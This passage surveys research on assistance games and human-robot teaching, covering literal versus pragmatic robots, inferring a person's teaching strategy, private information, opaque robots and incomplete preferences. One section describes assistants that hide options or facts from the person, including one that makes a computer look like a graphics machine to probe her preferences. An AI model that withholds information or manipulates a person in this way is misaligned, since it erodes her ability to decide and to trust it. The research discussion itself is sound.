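To measure inference, we let a robot start with equal probabilities for the two wishes, apply Bayes' rule to each action, and multiply the probabilities it gives to the true wishes. Under both models, x₁ proves θ₁ and x₃ proves θ₂, so only the three observations of x₂ matter. Under model A, x₂ is equally likely with either wish, and the robot stays at 1/2. Under model B, x₂ is twice as likely with θ₂, so the robot gives θ₂ a probability of 2/3. One of the three people had θ₁ and two had θ₂, which gives

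A: (1/2)³ = 0.125

B: (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148

Model B predicts worse and infers better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their data give 2.)

The reason is that the robot's prior is also wrong. It treats the two wishes as equally likely, but six of the nine people had θ₂. Model B's error about behaviour happens to offset this error. With the correct prior of 1/3 and 2/3, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. The example therefore shows that improving one of a robot's assumptions can make its conclusions worse while another is still wrong.

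Even without a bad prior, a model can also predict people's behaviour better without inferring their wishes any better. If people share some habit whatever their wishes, such as pausing before the first move, a model that includes it will predict their behaviour better. But the habit is equally likely under every wish, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule and doesn't help the robot infer what a person wants. Milli and Dragan mention fitting a model directly for inference as an alternative, but this is harder to compute because the score for each observation depends on the model's predictions under every possible wish.

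### Simulated people who make mistakes

A year earlier, Malik and colleagues had paired each kind of simulated person with each kind of robot in the cooking game with four recipes and three ingredients. The simulated people either taught as the joint optimum requires or played greedily, and they did so either perfectly or with Boltzmann noise. Each robot had planned for one of these four kinds of people. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right dish.

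| Person's behaviour | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect greedy person | Robot expects a noisy greedy person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Greedy, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Greedy, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

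Malik and colleagues conclude from the averages that teaching is important and protects the pair against the person's mistakes. Noise reduces success by only about three percentage points when the person teaches, but by almost thirty when the person is greedy. A follow-up with more noise levels, and with people biased towards waiting, gave similar results.

The columns also bear on the dispute over robots. A robot that expects a perfect greedy person does just as well with teachers as the two pragmatic robots do, so almost all the gain in this game comes from how the person plays. This makes sense when her signals mean much the same to both kinds of robot. If she prepares tomatoes, for example, a literal robot can also rule out a sandwich, because sandwiches contain none.

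The exception is the robot that expects a noisy greedy person. It does better with such a person than the other robots do, succeeding 48% of the time, but it succeeds with teachers only three quarters of the time. Because it expects noise, it presumably dismisses some deliberate signals as slips.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In the third row, a robot that expects a perfect teacher gets 74% with a perfect greedy person, while the robot planned for that greedy person gets 70%. If the second robot's plan is optimal, this should not happen on average. But the gap between teaching and greedy people is far too large to dismiss as chance. The main limitation is that the simulated teachers knew the optimal policy for this game, while real people have to find their own way of teaching.

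### Twelve people and two robots

To see whether people would teach, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with a virtual version of the cooking game. The twelve participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background. In each game, a participant and a robot had two turns each to prepare a given recipe from three ingredients. The robot moved first, and the participant could see its move before choosing. The participants played four games with a pragmatic robot and four with a literal one, and the number of possible recipes ranged from two to five.

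Across all games, pairs with the pragmatic robot did somewhat better, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). They did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no real difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

This result contrasts with the coloured-tile data, where the pragmatic robot had no advantage. But each participant played the five-recipe game only once with each robot, so the clearest finding depends on 24 games. The experimenters had also introduced one robot as a "student" and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching, so the participants knew which robot was designed to be taught, whereas an ordinary user might not.

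However, many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots. One said that with either robot, she chose ingredients that would eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most of them played that way, the study compares two robots working with people who teach both in the same way, and the pragmatic robot should do better. The short game may also have helped, because two turns allow few ways to teach, so the robot's model had fewer chances to go wrong than on a long walk across coloured tiles. Malik and colleagues make a similar point and call the study very preliminary.

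### Is control worth more than accuracy?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the case for literal robots by looking instead at how much control the person has over the result. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives her more control because it responds more to her actions than a literal one does, even if its model of her is wrong.

The table for the block game partly supports them. The pragmatic robot's replies are fixed before the person acts, so she can get either shape even if the robot is wrong about how she thinks, whereas with the literal robot she can get only the tall one. Similarly, in the simplified kitchen, only the pragmatic robot would ever make her soup.

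But control is of little use to somebody who doesn't know she has it, such as the greedy person who asks for the wide shape by accident. A greedy person who wants the wide shape gains from the pragmatic robot, but at this prior a person is three times as likely to want the tall one. The objection and the reply are both correct, because Milli and Dragan are concerned with what the pair earns on average when the person doesn't teach, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac with what she could achieve if she did.

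Which matters more depends partly on how often she will use the robot. After one or two wrong shapes, she may notice that a block on the side leads to the wide shape. From then on she can always get what she wants, and in this game she gives up nothing by sending the clearer signal. Experience would not help her with the literal robot if it started each game with the same prior. For a robot that a stranger will use once, the literal robot's higher average may matter more.

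The dispute also covers a limited range of cases. In the block game, the two robots give the same replies whenever the prior for the wide shape is above 1/3, so only a robot that leans strongly towards the tall shape can take control away from the person. The problem also arises near the end of the block game. In a longer task with reversible mistakes, a person can correct a robot after it goes wrong, as the Minecraft players did.

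This reply only partly answers the data. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their argument by calculation in a game with two actions and two goals, where a person could easily learn what each action means. In the experiment with coloured tiles, there were many possible paths for each of eight reward functions. The people in that experiment knew what they wanted to teach and tried to teach it, but the pragmatic robot interpreted them no better than the literal one.

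### Robots that work out whether she is teaching

A robot doesn't have to commit itself to one view of the person. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that it should treat her teaching strategy φ as a second unknown and update a joint belief about both:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ π(u | x, θ, φ) b(θ, φ)

where u is her action and x the situation in which she took it.

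One example is a robot that sorts ten screws into short and long ones without knowing where the person draws the line. In each round, the person points to one screw that counts as short, and the robot sorts the rest. Some people tend to point to a screw close to the line, which helps because every longer screw then probably counts as long. Others point to any short screw at random, and the robot learns only that the line is probably no lower than that screw's length.

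The simulation compared robots that always assumed one of these strategies with a robot that assumed a fixed mixture and one that updated its belief about the strategy. Averaged over 100,000 simulated users, the updating robot made the fewest errors. Its advantage over the fixed mixture comes only in later rounds with the same person, because in the first round it has not yet learned anything about the user. In one test, 90% of users pointed to a screw near the line, but the robot initially assumed that both strategies were equally common. The fixed mixture then did worse than always assuming the more common strategy, while the updating robot came to perform like one that had known each user's strategy from the start.

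The same idea would work in the block game. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the person teaches, and learns after each game which shape she wanted. If she wanted the tall shape and placed her block on top, the probability that she teaches rises to 2/3, and after a second such game to 4/5. If she ever uses the side for the tall shape, she can't be a perfect teacher. The pragmatic replies are better when the probability is above 1/3, so the robot would start with those and switch to the literal ones the first time she used the side for the tall shape. With a noisier model of a teacher, it would switch more slowly.

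All of this requires the person's real strategy to be close to one on the robot's list. The simulated users in the screw example followed one of two strategies the robot knew. Real people on the coloured tiles seem to have done something that neither of the two models captured, and a mixture of the models didn't help the robot. Losey and O'Malley also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect how the person teaches. Someone learning how to get the right shape from a robot would violate this assumption, although Losey and O'Malley suggest that the robot could allow for such changes by gradually forgetting old evidence.

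### Helping the person to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that if a literal robot does well with a good teacher, it may be better to build robots that people find easy to teach than robots that interpret people's actions more cleverly.

*Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) describes one way for a robot to teach people its conventions. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot tries to infer which object she wants to reach. Most people would aim straight at the object, but if a second object lies in nearly the same direction, an exaggerated movement away from the second object would make the goal clearer. The robot guides the arm along such an exaggerated path while helping her reach the object it thinks she wants. Over repeated tasks, she can learn which movements make her goal easiest for the robot to infer. But if the robot's first guess is wrong,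 it may guide her towards the wrong object.

A robot can also say what it needs to know. In the user study from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, but it didn't fully understand one of these requirements. In one condition, it only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed how it thought it should move, and in a third, it explained which part of the task it didn't understand. The experimenters told participants in the last two conditions to focus on whatever the robot seemed to be missing. The robot then has less need to guess whether the person is teaching, because it has asked her to and knows which feature her demonstration is meant to clarify.

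## When the person is also unsure of the reward

A robot that asks for a demonstration relies on the person to know what she wants. In almost every game so far, she knew θ and only the robot was unsure of it. Real people are often less certain. Someone rearranging her desk may find out what suits her only by trying it. The robot may know something about the payoffs that she doesn't, such as which bottle is too heavy for its arm. Each may hold a different part of the information, so that neither could find the best action alone. She may also care about two things she can't weigh against each other, in which case no single θ describes her wishes.

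### Two coins and two drawers

In a small invented game, the person and the robot each have only part of the information that determines where a prize is. Each tosses a fair coin and sees only their own result. The prize is in the left drawer if the coins match and in the right drawer if they differ. The person puts a red or a blue card on the table, and the choice of card does not itself affect the reward. The robot sees the card and opens one drawer, and both players earn 1 if it contains the prize.

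The robot's coin is equally likely to match hers or not, however hers lands, so she can't tell where the prize is. Based on what she knows, both cards are worth the same. A greedy person may therefore pick one at random, in which case the robot learns nothing from her choice and the pair succeeds half the time. If they have agreed that red means heads and blue means tails, the robot can work out how her coin landed and compare it with its own, so they always succeed.

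| Her coin | Her card | Robot's coin is heads | Robot's coin is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red | Left drawer | Right drawer |
| Tails | Blue | Right drawer | Left drawer |

The players are also in equilibrium if the person chooses cards at random and the robot ignores them. Reasoning about each other in levels, starting from greedy play, doesn't help them leave this equilibrium, because greedy play treats the two cards alike. A code with the cards' meanings swapped would work just as well, so the players also have to settle on a convention.

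Only the person needs to signal, because the robot acts last and can combine both pieces of information. If she opened the drawer instead, the robot would have to signal its coin to her.

### Why planning becomes harder

In the ordinary assistance game, the imagined coordinator needs a rule only for the person, but once the robot also has private information, the coordinator needs a rule for the robot too. Suppose each player has four actions and six possible pieces of private information. The coordinator must then choose among 4⁶ × 4⁶ (about 17 million) pairs of rules at a single step, compared with 16,384 options when only the person has private information.

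The shortcut that Malik and colleagues found also stops working in its original form. It relied on the person knowing everything that was hidden. Let w stand for what only the robot knows. Her best action is now the one that achieves

max over a of Σ b(w | θ) Q(a; θ, w)

where the sum runs over the possible values of w. She has to choose one action for all of them, and the best choice depends on how likely she thinks each value is. The planner therefore can't settle her action in advance and must work it out again for different beliefs.

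The coins do not change once they have fallen. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which only the person knows θ, but each player may keep seeing different things in the world. Finding the best pair of policies in these games is as hard as in general team problems. If the players share all their private information, the game becomes a POMDP again, so communication makes both the planning and the task simpler.

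### A robot that shows what it can't do

Sometimes only the robot knows the payoffs. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), people cleared a table with a robot arm. The person could put cups in a blue bin, move the bins and empty a bottle of water. The robot could stay idle, pick up the closest bottle or pick up both. The robot's planner had two facts that the person didn't know. The arm would knock the blue bin off the table unless the person moved a bin out of its way, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full.

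The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round.

| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, the robot moves first and the person responds with the action she believes is best. At first she only clears the cups. After each round, she learns the true payoffs of the robot's latest action with probability α, which Nikolaidis and colleagues set at 0.9. She learns nothing about its other actions. An older model assumed that she could learn the whole payoff table at once.

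The robot can teach her to empty the bottle only by trying to lift both bottles and failing. The three-round rewards below are calculated from the table and α.

| Robot's plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Stay idle | 6.00 |
| Pick up the closest bottle each time | 6.78 |
| Pick up the closest bottle once, then both | 4.60 |
| Pick up both each time | 7.56 |

The best plan earns nothing in the first round. With only two rounds, the same plan would earn 3.6, while the robot would earn 4 by staying idle. A robot that used the older model chose the third plan because it expected her to also learn about the heavy bottle from a broken bin.

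In an experiment with 60 people, those whose robot used the new model earned 42% more on average than those whose robot used the older one. The gain was 52% when the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next and entered the answer into the robot's program. The new model was not exactly right either. Only 73% of participants had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, though all had by the third. A few emptied it before they had seen the robot fail, because they had time.

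Planning is also easier when the robot knows what she has learned. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the robot should then keep to the best action she has learned until the end of the task. If switching to an unfamiliar action were worthwhile later, trying it earlier would have been worthwhile too, with more rounds left to benefit. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of robot actions times the number of rounds. But when the robot has to infer what she has learned, each action can be untried, tried or known to be learned, which gives 3ᵐ situations for m actions.

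### When revealing the robot's type doesn't pay

The table-clearing robot could accept one failure because it had two more rounds. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) ask in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* when a robot should leave the person uncertain about its type. Both players know the reward, but she doesn't know the robot's type, which is either capable or confused in their examples. They call a robot opaque if she ends up with the same belief about its type whichever type it is.

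In the simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. Ending at 0 earns a reward of 1, ending at 2 earns 2, and ending anywhere else earns nothing. In each of five steps, the person moves the pair 0.2 left or right or stays still, and the robot pushes the pair another 0.1. A capable robot can push either way, but a confused one only pushes left. The pair starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

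If the person knew the robot was capable, both would move right and earn 2. Sagheb and colleagues find that capable and confused robots should nevertheless both move left, earning 1 with the person. If she keeps moving left because she thinks the robot is probably confused, a capable robot that keeps pushing right leaves them at 0.1, where they earn nothing.

This result depends heavily on how slowly she learns. Only a capable robot can move right, so a single step to the right ought to settle the matter. But in another run of the same example, seeing a capable robot raised her belief only from 20% to 40%. A person who drew the full conclusion could start by moving right herself. If the robot did the same, they could carry on to 2, and if it moved left, they would still have time to return to 0. By the payoffs of the game, this plan earns

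0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

which is better than hiding the type. In their simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opaque play was best from fewer starting positions when people learned faster or had more time. In very short interactions, it could be best even with an ideal learner.

They tested two kinds of robot with real people. One followed the policy their method found to be best, which was opaque in these tasks. The other received a bonus for actions that revealed its type. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car online for three steps at a time, and 13 others built six-block towers with a robot arm. In both studies, people earned more with the opaque robot and had no clear preference between the two. The builders guessed the arm's type correctly 48% of the time with the opaque robot, no better than chance, and 75% of the time with the other.

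The tower game was unusually favourable to a predictable partner because choosing the same block earned 0.5 and choosing different ones lost 0.5, while a taller block added only 0.1. Knowing which block the robot would take therefore mattered far more than knowing what it could lift. The comparison also shows the harm in rewarding a robot for being informative regardless of how useful the information is. It doesn't show that a robot would do badly if it revealed its type only when this helped the task.

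### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

An opaque robot withholds facts about itself. The assistants that Emmons and colleagues study can also limit what the person sees of the world. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her strictly more information. Even an assistant that shares her reward might choose such an action in three situations.

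One case arises when the assistant knows something it can't say. A person asks her computer for the available versions of a piece of software. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs, but it can only remove entries from the list. If only one of four versions works, she has a 25% chance of picking it at random, but she always gets it if the assistant removes the other three. Unlike the coloured cards, the shortened list needs no agreed code, because she can take it at face value.

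This seems to conflict with a classic result that more information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work, the short list gives her information that the full list didn't. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If the assistant has no private information, or can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to hide individual facts either. In practice, messages take time to read and she may misunderstand them, so an assistant's ability to write text doesn't fully solve the problem.

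A greedy person gives the assistant a different reason to interfere. Suppose she is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later choose computers for her, so it needs to know whether she prefers ones built for graphics. Her choice between two ordinary machines won't reveal this unless the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a person who doesn't know about the trick chooses based on a false description. The assistant doesn't need the trick if she can state her preference or is willing to use her choice as a signal.

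The last reason comes from her mistakes. In their example, one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A long manual states which is better and by how much. A short summary states only which is better, so its average value is 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the rewards are these:

| What she reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward |
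|---|---|---|
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, both cases together | 87% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary does slightly better because she is careless when she knows that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues also point out that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include this. The result reverses at β = 0.1, where the manual yields about 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because a very noisy person benefits from knowing when the difference is large. An assistant that hid details for this reason would need an accurate model of her mistakes.

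In a simulation with five products, each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one that only the person could see and one that the assistant might see but the person could not. When the assistant had no private information, hiding a product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. Many people would not call this assistance, even though it follows from the shared reward.

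### A person who is still finding out what she likes

In the games of Emmons and colleagues, the person knows her own θ. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In a multi-armed bandit problem, somebody repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round of the assistive version, the person requests an option, the robot sees the request and decides which option she gets, and only she sees the resulting reward. This is nearly the reverse of the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where the robot sees the reward and the person knows her wish.

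A robot can harm a person by assuming she already knows her preferences. Suppose she knows that tea is worth 0.5 to her on average. Coffee would be worth 0.8 on average, but the first cup she tries is bad. If she always requests whatever has done best so far, she will ask for tea from then on. A robot that serves her most frequent request will assume she prefers tea and keep serving it, so she will never learn that she prefers coffee.

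The robot can avoid this by serving every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise serving what she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero if she most often requests the option with the best results so far. The robot tries options she would neglect, and learns from her requests which ones went well.

A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and the person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. She repeats her last option if it earned 1 and requests a different one if it earned 0. Alone, she does poorly because she leaves even the best option after a single bad result. But the robot can infer each reward from her next request, so it can choose options as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

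Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With a trained robot, the person who followed win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the best unaided learner's 3.2. The next table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward for five kinds of learner.

| How the person learns | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she knows what she wants |
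|---|---|---|
| Requests the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

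In four of the five rows, a robot that ignored her learning was worse than no robot. The small loss for the nearly optimal learner comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched her by serving exactly what she requested. A wrong model of how she learns could also be harmful, as most of the robots trained for other kinds of learner reduced the reward of the person in the first row.

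Across a wider set of learning rules, the pair had lower regret when the person's first five requests contained more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). A person who teaches has the same advantage over a greedy one, although these people weren't trying to teach. Win-stay-lose-shift is especially helpful here because the robot can overrule a bad request. In versions where the person's own choices took effect, signalling this way meant giving up reward, and the rule was much less attractive.

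When the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act, it learned a sensible order. It first tried the options on her behalf, then let her choose for a while, and finally used what her choices had revealed. All the learners were simulated, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows what rule a real person follows.

### When no single θ describes her

More experience should eventually teach a person whether she prefers tea or coffee, but it may not help her choose between a quiet flat and one in a good location. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models such a person with two or more utilities at once. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

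Suppose flat A scores 8 for quiet and 4 for location, flat B scores 4 and 8, and flat C scores 3 for both. The person will always reject C. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that, when forced to choose between A and B, she gives quiet a weight w and location a weight 1 − w, and that w varies a little between occasions. If w varies around one half, she will choose A on some days and B on others.

A robot that assumes a single utility will wrongly take these reversals for mistakes, or wrongly conclude that A and B are equally good. If flat A improved slightly, to 8.5 and 4.5, she would always choose it over the old A. If the old A and B had been equally good, she should then always choose the improved A over B as well. But she would still choose B whenever w is below about 0.44.

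This error matters in a game where the robot has a proposal and can carry it out, drop it, or let her decide. Letting her decide is always best if she never makes mistakes and the robot is unsure what she wants, because she will reject only bad proposals. It is never best if the robot is certain what she wants and she does make mistakes, because she can then only make things worse. A robot that has learned from forced choices and keeps no record of its uncertainty will therefore mistake a rational person for an unreliable one and stop consulting her.

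Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that two options are incomparable. A forced choice is ambiguous, because choosing A can mean that she prefers it or that she is torn. The extra answer lets a robot learn several utilities. In one test, the model recovered the shape of two hidden utilities from 100 choices among 60 options, though it already assumed that there were two.

The robot then compares outcomes by dominance, rejecting an option only if another is better for her overall under every utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting her decide is never dominated if she is rational. This is weaker than the earlier result that letting her decide was best, because acting alone may also be undominated. If she makes mistakes while the robot is certain of her utilities, the robot still has no reason to consult her.

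Incomplete preferences also affect what it means to play the game well, because a joint optimum requires a single number for each pair of policies. A pair that ends with flat A earns 8 and 4, and one that ends with flat B earns 4 and 8, so neither scores higher on both measures. The players can rule out flat C together, but they can't choose between A and B by calculating expected reward.
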